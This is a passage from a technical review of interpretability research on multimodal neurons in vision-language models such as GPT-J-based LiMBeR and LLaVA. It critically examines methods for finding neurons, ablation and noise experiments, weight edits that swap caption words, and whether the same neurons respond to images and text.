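Newer methods mostly try to fix weaknesses in these scores. In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) object to scoring neurons in isolation. Their method, HONES, first looks for attention heads that matter for a task by replacing each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer and measuring how much performance falls. It then disrupts the important heads one at a time and recomputes every neuron's contribution score at the last token. A neuron ranks highly only if its contribution drops when these heads are disrupted.

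This removes a weakness in the contribution score, which can't distinguish a neuron that promotes "horse" because of the picture from one that promotes it because the preceding words make a horse likely. HONES would discard the second neuron unless its input also came through an important head. Wang, Hu and Jiang tested HONES on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, whose language models had both learned from images. They report that even within one model, the layers where the neurons concentrate vary with the task, for example between captioning and reading text in an image.

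Most of these searches are also limited to scoring one token at a time. If a noun takes several tokens, they use only the first, which is why one of Sato and Takagi's neurons for "traffic light" decodes to "Tra" and "trail". Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, designed a search that isn't tied to single tokens or to the model's vocabulary. They also let a neuron belong to a concept to some degree instead of wholly or not at all, and describe how several neurons support a concept together.

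*Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) analyzes the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of MLP neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. The method describes each feature twice, once from the image patches and once from the words that activate it, and labels the feature multimodal if the two descriptions agree closely enough. The paper calls these features "neurons", but they are not neurons of the language model, so its counts can't be compared with those from the other methods.

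Researchers can also switch neurons off instead of scoring them. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) sets the weights around a neuron to zero and selects the neuron if the model's output changes enough for every input of a given kind. This is direct evidence that a neuron matters, but not that it matters for a particular word. The computation required also grows with the number of neurons, so *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, recommends screening neurons with gradients first and then using interventions on those that remain.

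Gradient estimates have the errors already described, but *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports that they get near-state-of-the-art results on a standard benchmark. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) still warns that they can be unreliable.

### One population or several stages?

The methods disagree about layers mostly because they score neurons at different token positions. Scoring at the patches favours early layers, as already noted. Scoring at the last token favours late layers, because a neuron there can respond to the picture only after attention has brought information about it to that token. The results mostly follow this pattern.

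| Search | Language model | Position read | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution score | GPT-J, frozen | Image patches | Mostly 5 to 10 of 28 |
| Attribution score | MiniGPT-4's, probably frozen | Image positions | Earlier |
| Painted-out object, then gradient | MiniGPT-4's, probably frozen | Image positions | Middle to later |
| Contribution score | InstructBLIP's, frozen; LLaVA's and mPLUG-Owl2's, tuned | Last token | Higher |
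| NAM | GILL's, frozen | Last token, it appears | Middle and higher |
| Gradient search, six examples | GILL's, frozen | Last token, it appears | 26 to 31 of 32 |

Tuning the language model doesn't explain the pattern, because frozen models appear in both the early and the late groups. The third row fits the pattern least well. Unless the uniform threshold produced that result, there are both earlier and later kinds of neurons at the image positions.

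So the methods most likely find neurons from several stages of one process. Early neurons at the patches add coarse information about the content, such as "animal" or "vehicle". Later neurons at the same positions make it more specific, attention moves it to the end of the prompt, and late neurons there turn it into a particular noun. The stages probably share some neurons, as the heat maps from LLaVA suggest.

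This account is an inference from separate studies of different models. None reports how many neurons two searches share across a whole set of photos, or shows that the early neurons drive the late ones. Both would be fairly easy to check in LiMBeR. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) scores neurons in text models at every token position and keeps the highest value. The same approach in GPT-J would score neurons at the patches and at the last token on the same scale. To test whether the early neurons drive the late ones, one could switch off the early neurons at the patches and measure the late ones at the last token.

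## What happens to the caption when the neurons are switched off or rewritten?

An attribution score only estimates what a neuron does. Researchers can test the estimate by changing the neurons and seeing whether the caption changes. Schwettmann and colleagues did this in GPT-J for every photo in COCO's validation set. For each photo, they ranked neurons by attribution score for the first noun in the caption, set the highest-ranked ones to zero and measured the noun's probability again. Setting 6,400 neurons to zero, about 1.4% of GPT-J's total, lowered the probability by 80% on average. Doing the same to 6,400 random neurons in the same layers barely changed it.

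If a word's probability falls by 80%, its odds fall at least fivefold, so its log-odds fall by at least 1.6. That drop is more than ten times the sum of the 20 highest attribution scores for any of the seven example photos, so the effect presumably comes from many small contributions.

### From a dog to a tiger

The team also had GPT-J write new captions as the number of ablated neurons grew. These are three of their eight examples.

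| Neurons off | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a dog with a cat | a man surfing on a wave | the facade of the cathedral |
| 50 | a dog and a cat | a man in a kayak on a lake | the facade of the church |
| 100 | a lion and a zebra | a man in a kayak on a lake | the facade of the church |
| 200 | a dog and a cat | a man in a kayak on a lake | the facade |
| 400 | a lion and a lioness | a man in a kayak on a lake | the exterior of the church |
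| 800 | a tiger and a tiger | a man in a kayak | the exterior of the church |
| 1,600 | a tiger and a tiger | a girl in a red dress walking on the beach | the dome |
| 3,200 | a tiger | a girl in a red dress | the dome |
| 6,400 | a tiger | a girl in the water | the exterior |

When neurons are switched off, the captions mostly shift to related things. Even with 6,400 neurons off, GPT-J's caption for the dog photo still names an animal. Information about the broad category must therefore also reach the caption by other routes, perhaps through neurons further down the ranking or through attention alone. The shift to related things also fits the information BEIT supplies, which is often enough to identify the kind of animal but not the species.

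Some of the drift may come from GPT-J's tendencies as a language model. It always produces a fluent caption, and lions and zebras often appear together in text. In another example, however, the caption for a cake with a message on it changed to "a man who is a fan of football" and finally to "the day".

The dog also returns to the caption when 200 neurons are removed, after disappearing at 100. This can happen because GPT-J always writes the most probable word. When two words are nearly tied, a small change in their probabilities can reverse their order, and removing a few more neurons can reverse it again. The caption can therefore change when the effect is tiny or stay the same when it is large, so the fall in probability is the better measure.

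More surprisingly, the first noun survived in all eight captions when 50 neurons were switched off, even though the team had chosen those neurons for their effect on that noun. Five of the captions changed in other ways. The second lost "surfing" but kept "man", and the third lost "cathedral" but kept "facade". The model may have preferred the first noun to the alternatives by a wider margin than it did later words. Even so, the neurons chosen for their effect on "man" evidently also affect "surfing".

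The team repeated the experiment with only the readable neurons, meaning those that had passed their word filter. About half of the high-scoring neurons pass, so the first 400 readable ones should lie roughly within the top 800 overall. Removing those 400 left "a dog and a cat", while removing all of the top 800 gave "a tiger and a tiger", so the neurons that decode to fragments and punctuation seem to affect the caption too. In one photo, though, removing 50 readable neurons changed "the bridge at night" to "the street at night", while GPT-J still wrote "the bridge" without the top 1,600 overall.

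### Were random neurons a fair comparison?

The team picked each photo's neurons for their estimated effect on a word, then measured how switching them off affected the same word. The ablation confirms that the estimates are good enough for the neurons as a group. But it doesn't show that the neurons detect dogs, because neurons that GPT-J needs to write any noun under any picture would pass the same test.

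Zeroing random neurons doesn't rule this out, because many of them were probably close to zero already. In the Wikipedia model that Geva and colleagues studied, at least half of a layer's neurons were inactive on a typical input. Zeroing an inactive neuron does nothing, whatever its role. Neurons with high attribution scores, by contrast, tend to be far from zero. A better control would zero neurons from the same layers that are just as active and have output weights of similar length.

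Swapping neurons between photos would be even more informative, for example by captioning the photo of the dog with the top 6,400 neurons for the cake switched off. If "dog" again became 80% less likely, the neurons would be involved in captioning generally. If its probability hardly changed, they would be specific to the content of the photo. Schwettmann and colleagues used this kind of swap as a baseline when they compared neurons' words with photos, but not for the ablation.

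When the team removed neurons chosen for "dog", "cat" disappeared from the caption too. Sato and Takagi found that adding noise to neurons in MiniGPT-4 chosen by attribution score also damaged most captions of other photos, although their noise was very strong.

Schwettmann and colleagues also don't specify whether they zeroed the neurons only at the image patches or at the text positions as well. If they zeroed them at both, part of the 80% could come from neurons that help GPT-J write the word "dog" whether or not there is a picture.

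### What value should replace a neuron's own?

Setting a neuron to zero removes the information it carried, but it can also insert false information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Suppose a neuron has a value of about 2 for every photo, and later layers rely on that value. The neuron carries no information about the photo, yet setting it to zero would disrupt those layers.

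To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's value with the constant that does the least damage. For a component with value $a(x)$ on input $x$, they choose

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\text{loss when } a \text{ replaces } a(x)\,\right],$$

where the loss measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original's. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. Zero and the mean are themselves constants. A random replacement averages over many constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member.

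One comparison of ablation methods used GPT-2-small, which had to complete sentences such as one in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives an apple to someone. The ablated components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks. The reference method was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's value with its value from a matching sentence with different names.

| Replacement value | Agreement with counterfactual ablation (rank correlation) | Optimal constant's damage as a share of this method's (median) |
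|---|---|---|
| Zero | .590 | 11.1% |
| Value from another input | .828 | 17.7% |
| Mean | .825 | 33.0% |
| Optimal constant | .907 | 100% |

So for the median component, about 89% of the damage from zeroing came from spoofing. Zeroing was also the worst method for ranking the components by importance. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) likewise reports that zeroing is too aggressive, because it makes more components look necessary than mean replacement does.

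These numbers don't carry over directly to GPT-J's neurons. An attention head's output may never be near zero in normal use, but a GELU neuron's output often is, so zero is an ordinary value for any one neuron. That doesn't make it ordinary for 6,400 to be zero at once. If most of these are in layers 5 to 10, like the top 100, they make up as many as one in 15 of the neurons in those layers. The set probably also includes neurons that are active for nearly every photo, and zeroing those is the most likely to cause spoofing.

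Replacing each neuron's value with its mean over many varied photos would remove most of this problem. A learned constant might do better. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace computations inside models, describes learning one by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. The photos used to learn the constant would have to be varied, because with photos of dogs alone, the best constant for a dog neuron would be its usual value for dogs, and the ablation would show no effect. To match the counterfactual test more closely, one could take each neuron's value from a copy of the same photo with the dog painted out, as Sato and Takagi did in their search.

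Adding noise is a common alternative to setting values to zero, but it is awkward with pictures. In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) applied a standard noise test to LLaVA. The test adds noise to the input, then restores parts of the original computation to see which ones recover the answer. The noise covers only a few words in text, but for a picture it had to cover 576 image vectors, and restoring even ten layers at a time did not recover the answer.

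### Noise in five neurons

Pan and colleagues changed far fewer neurons. For each noun in a LLaVA caption, they took the five neurons with the highest contribution scores and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to their output weights. LLaVA had captioned one photo "a tree with many branches and leaves, set against a blue sky". After they added noise to the neurons for "sky", the new caption described the tree and its leaves but didn't mention the sky. LLaVA wrote meaningless strings of letters when they added noise to the neurons for "branches". Adding noise to five random neurons didn't change the caption.

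The paper gives no overall success rate, but it tabulates results for 22 nouns from five photos. The noun disappeared from the caption in 18 cases and remained in four. About five of the 18 captions without the noun were partly or wholly gibberish. In some of the others only the wording changed, with "man" becoming "person" and "field" becoming "countryside", so LLaVA had evidently still detected a man and a field.

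This took only five neurons, whereas reliably suppressing a noun in GPT-J took thousands, but the interventions were very different. Zeroing removes a neuron's contribution, while noise replaces it with one that may be much larger. Each of these neurons has 5,120 output weights, so the noise vector has a length of about $0.5 \times \sqrt{5120} \approx 36$. Weights in models of this size are typically a few hundredths or smaller, so the noise was probably many times longer than the original vector. An active neuron would then add a large random vector to the residual stream at the position where LLaVA generates its next word, so it is unsurprising that the result was gibberish.

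The random control is even weaker here than in GPT-J. Adding noise to a neuron's output weights has no effect unless the neuron is active. Neurons chosen by contribution score are almost certain to be active at the last token, but most random neurons are not. Adding noise to the five most active neurons would have been a much better comparison.

### Turning a cat into a monkey

Because noise sometimes made a word vanish cleanly, Pan and colleagues wondered whether a carefully chosen change could put a particular word in its place. Let $u_0$ be the unembedding's row for the old word, say "cat", and $u_1$ its row for the new one, "monkey". For a neuron with activation $A$ and output weights $v$, they look for a change $\Delta$ that minimises

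$$\text{loss} = A\,\big[(v + \Delta)\cdot u_0 - (v + \Delta)\cdot u_1\big] + \beta\,\lVert \Delta \rVert.$$

The part in square brackets, times $A$, is the neuron's direct effect on "cat" minus its direct effect on "monkey". The last term is a penalty meant to keep the change small and so preserve other words. Pan and colleagues edit the top five neurons, starting from $\Delta = 0$ and taking 1,000 steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 and $\beta = 4$. They treat $A$ as fixed, so they don't have to rerun LLaVA during these steps.

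The first part of the loss falls fastest when $\Delta$ points along $d = u_1 - u_0$, and the penalty doesn't depend on the direction of $\Delta$. Starting from zero, gradient descent therefore moves straight along $d$. The procedure amounts to adding a multiple of $d$ to the neuron's output weights, and only the size of that multiple remains to be determined.

In an example with two dimensions instead of 5,120, let $A = 2$, $u_0 = (3, 0)$ and $u_1 = (0, 4)$. Then $d = (-3, 4)$, which has length 5. The first part of the loss pulls $\Delta$ along $d$ with a strength of $2 \times 5 = 10$, and the penalty pulls it back with a strength of 4. The net pull is 6, so each step makes $\Delta$ longer by $0.001 \times 6 = 0.006$.

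| Steps | $\Delta$ | Change in the "cat" logit | Change in the "monkey" logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | (−1.8, 2.4) | −10.8 | +19.2 |
| 1,000 | (−3.6, 4.8) | −21.6 | +38.4 |
| 2,000 | (−7.2, 9.6) | −43.2 | +76.8 |

The penalty and the gain both grow in proportion to the length of $\Delta$, at rates of 4 and 10 respectively, so the penalty slows the edit's growth but doesn't limit it. The loss has no minimum, and the size of the edit depends on when gradient descent stops. If $\beta$ were above 10, the penalty would outweigh the gain from the start and the weights would hardly move.

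With a squared norm, $\beta \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$, the penalty would pull back harder as $\Delta$ grew, and the edit would settle at $A d / 2\beta$. In the example that is $(-0.75, 1)$, which raises "monkey" by 8 and lowers "cat" by 4.5. The published learning rate and number of steps would bring the edit almost exactly there, so perhaps the experiments used a squared norm. But *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, has the same unsquared penalty. The instructions for Pan and colleagues' public code don't settle the matter, because they cover the search for neurons but not the editing.

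### What the edited models wrote

The edits often worked well. LLaVA's original caption for one photo described a white cat sleeping in a tree. After edits to five neurons, the caption replaced the cat with a monkey, a clock or an iPhone, depending on the target of the edit.

| Target | LLaVA | InstructBLIP | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| monkey | a white monkey sleeping in a tree | a white monkey sleeping in a tree | a white monkey sleeping on a tree branch |
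| clock | a white clock sitting on a tree stump | a white clock sleeping in a tree | a clock clocking in a tree trunk |
| iPhone | a white iPhone lying on a tree stump | a white iPhone 3Gs sitting on a tree stump | a white iPhone sitting on a tree branch |
| food | a white food in a tree | a white food sleeping in a tree | a white food food sleeping on a tree branch |

Pan and colleagues also tested whether an edit carries over to other photos. They changed "bird" to "cat" using a photo of a bird on a beach, then showed the edited LLaVA a photo of a pigeon standing in a puddle. It described a cat sitting in a puddle. When they changed "bird" to "horse" instead, it described a horse in a pond. The caption for a photo of a river with no bird in it did not change.

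This is better evidence of selectivity than the noise test. The new output weights are permanent, so they would push "cat" or "horse" into any caption if the neurons were strongly active while the model wrote it. Apparently the neurons weren't active enough for the river photo. But this is only one photo, and a moderate push towards "horse" could leave the caption unchanged if the model scored "river" much higher.

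Many edited captions go wrong by repeating the new word, as in "a white bag bag bag", "a tree tree" and "a bowl bowl of water". The neurons probably stay active for a few tokens after the noun and make the same word more likely each time. An edit larger than necessary would make the repetition worse, and nothing in the loss limits the edit to the size needed.

Other failures come from editing tokens instead of words. When the target was "ship", LLaVA put a dog on "a ship shipment". Targets of "water", "hall" and "tower" produced "waterlogged", "hallway" and "towering". The edit raises a token's logit, and the model then continues from that token to suit the context. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they can only swap one token for another, which excludes the many words made of several tokens.

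### Why the picture may not have changed

An edit that makes LLaVA write "monkey" under a photo of a cat doesn't necessarily make LLaVA treat the animal as a monkey. The edit doesn't change a neuron's input weights, so the neuron still fires the same way for the same input. It changes only what the neuron adds to the residual stream, along the direction that separates the two words at the output. Most of the edited neurons are in the higher layers, so few layers remain to use the change.

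The captions support this reading. In InstructBLIP's caption, the clock is still white and asleep in a tree. When the team changed "forest" to "hall", LLaVA described a man in the hallway of a cave with rocks and trees around him, which is still a fair description of the original photo. Sometimes the rest of the caption adapts, as when LLaVA's clock sits on a stump instead of sleeping. But each word a language model generates depends on the words before it, so after "clock" it would tend to avoid "sleeping" even if its representation of the picture had not changed.

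A simple test would be to ask the edited model questions it can answer without the swapped word, such as whether the animal has whiskers or what sound it makes. Answers that fit a cat would show that the edit had changed only the model's word for the animal. Pan and colleagues report only captions. Their stated aim is to control the text, for example by replacing sensitive words, and changing the word is enough for that.

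### Does a successful edit show where a concept is stored?

The success of the edits does not by itself show that Pan and colleagues had found the right neurons. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this kind of inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using facts that GPT-J had learned from text. For each of 652 facts, they added noise to the subject's name so that GPT-J no longer gave the answer. Then they restored the original MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. Layers that restore much of the probability presumably carry the fact.

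Separately, they made GPT-J give false answers using ROME, an editing method that rewrites one MLP layer's output weights, at each of nine layers. If the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it, edits should work best in the layers that had restored the answer. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice in GPT-J, the correlation between restoration and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was near zero. Across all nine, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the restoration results raised this to 94.8%.

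These percentages need careful interpretation because ROME left little variation for anything else to explain. It succeeded almost completely in every layer except the last, with average scores above 96%. But even when Hase and colleagues tried three other editing methods, and tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact, the restoration results never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. Zeroing layers to find the important ones, which is closer to what Schwettmann and colleagues did with neurons, predicted editing success no better.

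Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit in one layer can override what the others contributed. They conclude that where a model stores a fact and where to edit the model to change that fact are separate questions. Locating the fact may still correctly explain how the model works, but a successful edit adds no evidence for that explanation.

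In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) developed a way to find the best possible edit at any given location in a language model. In one case, the best edits at random locations could change the model's behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model, which undermined what had looked like strong evidence for a particular location.

Basu and colleagues looked at the same question for pictures. They asked LLaVA factual questions, such as which city the building in a photo is in. To find which layers mattered, they replaced "this building" with the name of another landmark, then restored the original activations a few layers at a time. Restoring the first four MLP layers had the largest effect. When the language model that LLaVA started from was given text versions of the questions, layers 4 to 7 had the largest effect.

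They then edited one early MLP layer, changing what it outputs at the last word of "this building". Gradient descent first finds an output $z$ that makes the right answer likely. A formula then gives new weights that produce something close to $z$ while staying close to the old weights. If $a$ is the vector of neuron activations at that word and $m$ the layer's old output, the new output is

$$\frac{\lambda\, m + \lVert a \rVert^2\, z}{\lambda + \lVert a \rVert^2}.$$

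This is a weighted average of the old output and the desired one, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Because the penalty here is a squared norm, this edit has a definite best size, unlike the edit defined by Pan and colleagues' loss as printed. On about 450 questions that LLaVA had got wrong, the average probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, or to 0.76 when the questions were rephrased. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%.

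Early layers were the best place to edit, so the search found a good location in this case. But edits in the middle and late layers also worked to some degree, which Basu and colleagues compare to the findings of Hase's team. They use averages, whereas Hase and colleagues matched the restoration results for each fact with the edits to that fact. A search can find a layer that is generally good for editing without showing where the model keeps any particular fact. The edit also acts on a word in the question, so it tells us little about neurons at the image patches.

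Recent work on unlearning, which tries to remove specific knowledge from a trained model, is divided on whether finding where the knowledge is stored helps to remove it. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that testing one search method against locations found by another only measures whether the two agree. It instead chooses where a model will store something before training it on the data, so that the correct location is known. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which a search accurately identified the planted location, but that location didn't predict where to intervene. In contrast, *GROM* (2026) found that editing layers chosen by an attribution method worked better than editing the same number of random layers on all four of its benchmarks, although the margin varied from slight to very large.

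The missing comparison for Pan and colleagues' edits would take little compute. Their formula can add a multiple of $u_1 - u_0$ to the output weights of any neuron, and if that neuron is active enough when LLaVA is about to write "cat", the caption should name a monkey. One could apply the formula to five equally active neurons that don't decode to anything like "cat". If editing these neurons worked just as well and still left the river alone, the original edits would be no evidence that the original five had a special role. If it also put monkeys into unrelated captions, the search would have found neurons that are active for the right pictures, though not necessarily the place where LLaVA recognises a cat.

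## Do the same neurons respond when the concept is read instead of seen?

In CLIP, a multimodal neuron responds both to a picture of a thing and to its written name. Schwettmann and colleagues showed a different link between images and words in GPT-J, where neuron L14.u2019 fires on image patches that show a horse and promotes words for horses. They report no test of whether it also fires when GPT-J reads about horses.

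A neuron can promote a word without responding to it, because the two depend on different weights. A neuron responds to whatever makes $k_n \cdot h$ large and promotes the words for which $u_w \cdot v_n$ is large, and nothing in the architecture ties $k_n$ to $v_n$. For example, a neuron that fires on the word "saddle" and promotes "horse" would help GPT-J predict text, since "horse" often comes up soon after "saddle". Firing on "horse" would help little, because the next word is rarely "horse" again, so training might well leave the neuron silent there. If the neuron also fired on patches showing a horse, it would pass all of Schwettmann and colleagues' tests without ever responding to the word "horse".

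The later searches don't fill this gap. Pan and colleagues found the same neurons for several photos of one concept, but they were comparing photos with photos. Their heat maps are slightly more relevant, but they connect seeing a hat with writing "hat", not with reading it.

GPT-J learned all its weights from text, so L14.u2019 presumably fires for some text. It could fire for the word "horse" or for any text leading up to a mention of a horse. Geva, Schuster and colleagues' method for text models, which collects the passages that activate a neuron most, would show which.

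### A direct test

To compare reading with seeing for every neuron, one could take photos and captions of, say, 50 things. The photos would go through BEIT, the projection and GPT-J as usual, but the captions would go through GPT-J alone, because attention would carry information from a preceding photo to the words. For each concept, one would then list the 100 most active neurons for the photos and the 100 most active for the captions, and count the neurons on both lists.

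Two random lists of 100 neurons from GPT-J's 458,752 would share about 0.02 neurons on average, so almost any two real lists would overlap more than chance predicts. Neurons that are active for every input would appear on both lists whatever the concept. A better baseline is the overlap between the list for photos of horses and the list for captions about something unrelated, such as pizza, and only overlap beyond that baseline is evidence of neurons specific to horses.

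The number and position of tokens can also distort the result. A photo has 196 patches and a caption has perhaps ten tokens, so taking each neuron's highest activation gives the photo many more chances to produce a large value. In *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, Shukor and Cord (2024) found vectors with extremely large norms at start and separator tokens, which could activate neurons for reasons unrelated to the caption.

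In the frozen models they studied, image vectors were also much longer than text vectors, at least in the early layers. An MLP receives a normalised copy of the residual stream, so a longer vector doesn't directly make its neurons more active. But early layers barely change the direction of such long vectors, as Fan and colleagues found in LLaVA. A neuron that relies on what those layers add might respond to "horse" in text but not to a photo of a horse.

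Shukor and Cord also found that image vectors tend to point in one shared direction and text vectors in another. In Vicuna's residual stream, the average image vector and the average text vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. This difference can hide a neuron whose input weights detect a concept equally well in images and text. Suppose the direction shared by all image vectors adds 1 to a neuron's input $Z$, the direction shared by all text vectors subtracts 3, and anything to do with horses adds 2.

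| Input | $Z$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of a horse | 3 | 3.00 |
| Other photo | 1 | 0.84 |
| Text about a horse | −1 | −0.16 |
| Other text | −3 | 0.00 |

A horse raises this neuron's $Z$ by 2 in both photos and text, even though the neuron seems to respond only to pictures when judged by its activations, and its output has almost no effect when the model reads. A good test would therefore record $Z$ as well as the activation, and compare horses with other things separately for photos and for text.

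### Do pictures and captions use the same weights?

Shukor and Cord ran a similar test on weights instead of neurons. They kept Vicuna, OPT or Llama 2 frozen and trained a small transformer for each dataset to connect an image, video or audio encoder to it. To find the weights that mattered most for each kind of input, they used Wanda, a pruning method that multiplies the size of a weight by the typical size of the signal reaching it. They ran it on a few hundred examples of each kind, kept the top 70% or 50% of weights, and compared the resulting sets. They fed in the captions without pictures, as a direct test requires.

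In Vicuna, the set for photos from GQA and the set for COCO captions had an intersection over union of 0.65. Shukor and Cord call this overlap high but give no chance level. If each set is a random share $p$ of the weights, the expected value is

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p},$$

which is 0.54 for sets of 70% and 0.33 for sets of 50%. The true chance level is probably higher, because a weight has the same size whatever the input, and large weights will tend to make it into both sets.

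Comparing two collections of photos gives a more useful baseline. The sets for GQA and VQAv2, both photos with questions, had an overlap of 0.69, hardly more than the 0.65 between photos and captions. This suggests that the model handles pictures with nearly the same weights as text, although each photo collection had its own trained connection to Vicuna, which could have made the two sets of image vectors less alike than the photos themselves.

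The results for LLaVA-1.5 support this explanation. In that model, one connection served all the image data. Shukor and Cord tested the original, in which the language model had been tuned, and versions in which it was frozen. The overlap was about 0.95 between image collections and 0.87 between text collections, but only about 0.6 between images and text. So pictures and text seem to use noticeably different weights when the connection is the same.

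Text and images rely on many of the same weights. Shukor and Cord used captions alone to choose 30% of a model's weights to remove, then tested the pruned model on captioning photos. It did only slightly worse than before, and the drop was especially small for OPT and Llama 2. They also kept only the OPT weights that ranked in the top 70% for all of many tasks, which left 53% of the total. The CIDEr score on COCO fell from 132.8 to 106.8, whereas keeping a random 53% gave a score of zero.

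The core may consist largely of weights that OPT needs to write any English sentence. Each set pools many photos or captions, so the comparison can't show whether a photo of a horse and the word "horse" have more in common than a photo of a horse and the word "pizza". A weight can also be important when its neuron is inactive. For a weight leading into a neuron, Wanda measures the signal in the residual stream, which can be strong even if the neuron doesn't activate. The score depends on the neuron's own activation only for the weights leading out of it.

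### Neurons active at both patches and words

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) recorded all 352,256 MLP neurons in the 7-billion-weight version of LLaVA-1.5 for *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*. They used 23,000 photos with detailed descriptions and examined the 50 inputs that activated each neuron most. They scaled each neuron's activations from 0 to 10, with 10 as its maximum. An input counted as activating the neuron visually if more than four image patches scored above 2, and textually if more than two text tokens scored above 3.

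By this measure, 5.5% of neurons, or about 19,000, were clearly multimodal, meaning that more than 80% of their top inputs met both conditions. Another 5.4% clearly responded only to pictures, and 14.2% only to text. So about half of the neurons that clearly responded to pictures also responded to text. But most of LLaVA's neurons didn't fit clearly into any category.

The examples look like multimodal neurons in the CLIP sense. One neuron is active at image patches showing doughnuts and at words about doughnuts, and another at patches showing zebras and at the words "walking", "running" and "standing". But the text came after the photo in the same input, so attention could have carried information from the photo to the text, and the neurons might be responding to that information rather than to the words. Running the same description without the photo would settle this, but *A Survey on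 Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) described the effect of adding a picture to identical text as underexplored.

The 5.5% figure also has no baseline from unrelated images and descriptions. A neuron meets both conditions if it is active at five of LLaVA's 576 patches and three words of the description, even if the patches and words concern different things. A neuron that fires on prominent objects and on nouns in general could therefore meet both conditions for nearly every input.

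Xu and colleagues partly checked whether the concepts match. GPT-4o wrote one explanation for each neuron, such as "words related to airplanes and airports". From this explanation, an image-segmentation program predicted which image patches would activate the neuron, and GPT-4o predicted which words would. For a sample of 800 multimodal neurons, the correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 0.235. This figure combines the correlations for patches and for words, so the explanations could fit the text well and the images poorly. The correlation was still 0.175 when GPT-4o based its explanations on random inputs, so most of the score doesn't depend on seeing the inputs that activated the neuron most.

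### How specific are modality-specific neurons?

In *MINER*, Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that matter for one kind of input in Qwen2-VL, whose language model had learned from images. They scored each neuron separately for image tokens, text tokens and the special tokens that mark where an image begins or ends. The scores were based on how often and how strongly the neuron was active and how much attention those tokens received. When they set the highest-scoring 2% of neurons to zero, the model's average score over several tests fell from 0.56 to between 0.24 and 0.51, depending on the data used to choose the neurons. Zeroing a random 2% had no effect, though random neurons are a weak control here too.

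Huang and colleagues call these neurons modality-specific, but the same neuron can rank highly for both images and text. When they chose neurons using photo captioning, accuracy on MMLU, a text-only exam, fell from 69% to 52%, while neurons chosen using MMLU itself lowered it only to 59%. This suggests that some neurons that matter for captioning also matter for reading. But the captioning input also included a short text prompt and special tokens, and the neurons chosen for those might have caused the drop.

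Most of the neurons were in early layers, which Huang and colleagues interpret as a sign that different kinds of input converge there. Xu and colleagues, however, found that clearly multimodal neurons were most common in late layers. The results needn't conflict, because a neuron in layer 2 can be important for images without responding to text.

### Writing a dog and drawing a dog

Fang and colleagues list "cross-modal invariance" in their abstract among the properties that NAM revealed, and the 2025 survey repeats the phrase. But Fang and colleagues' experiments compare outputs. They gave GILL, whose language model is frozen, a photo and looked for the neurons that help it write "dog" and the neurons that help it generate a picture of a dog. This comparison doesn't show whether either group responds when GILL reads "dog".

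Even for outputs, they report only partial overlap and conclude that the most important neurons differ between words and pictures. They measured invariance across samples by having GILL describe or generate the same thing ten times and counting the neurons that appeared every time, without comparing words with pictures.

In two of the six printed examples, a horse and a bicycle, the same neuron ranks highest for both the word and the generated picture. The model has about half a million neurons, so these matches can't be a coincidence. But NAM can rank a neuron highly just because its activation is high. If Fang and colleagues read both activations at the same token, a very active neuron would automatically rank highly for both outputs.

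### What "multimodal" can mean so far

| Study | Language model | Text run without a picture? | Compares the same concept? | Baseline for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shukor and Cord | Vicuna, OPT and Llama 2, frozen; LLaVA-1.5's, frozen or tuned | Yes | No | Other image and text collections |
| Xu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5's, tuned | No | Partly, through explanations | None from unrelated pairs |
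| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2-VL's, tuned | For MMLU only | No | Random neurons, for damage only |
| Fang and colleagues | GILL's, frozen | No | Yes, but for outputs | None |

None of these studies combines a frozen language model, separate text and a comparison of single concepts. The best evidence for neurons that respond to a concept in both pictures and text comes from Xu and colleagues, but training on images could have produced such neurons in their model. So far, calling L14.u2019 and the other GPT-J neurons "multimodal" has meant only that pictures activate them and that they promote related words. Some of them probably respond to the written words too, since Krojer and colleagues found that image vectors in other frozen models resemble the vectors of fitting words in context. But a resemblance between whole vectors doesn't guarantee that any particular neuron responds similarly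 to both.

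## Did the neurons exist before the projection was trained?

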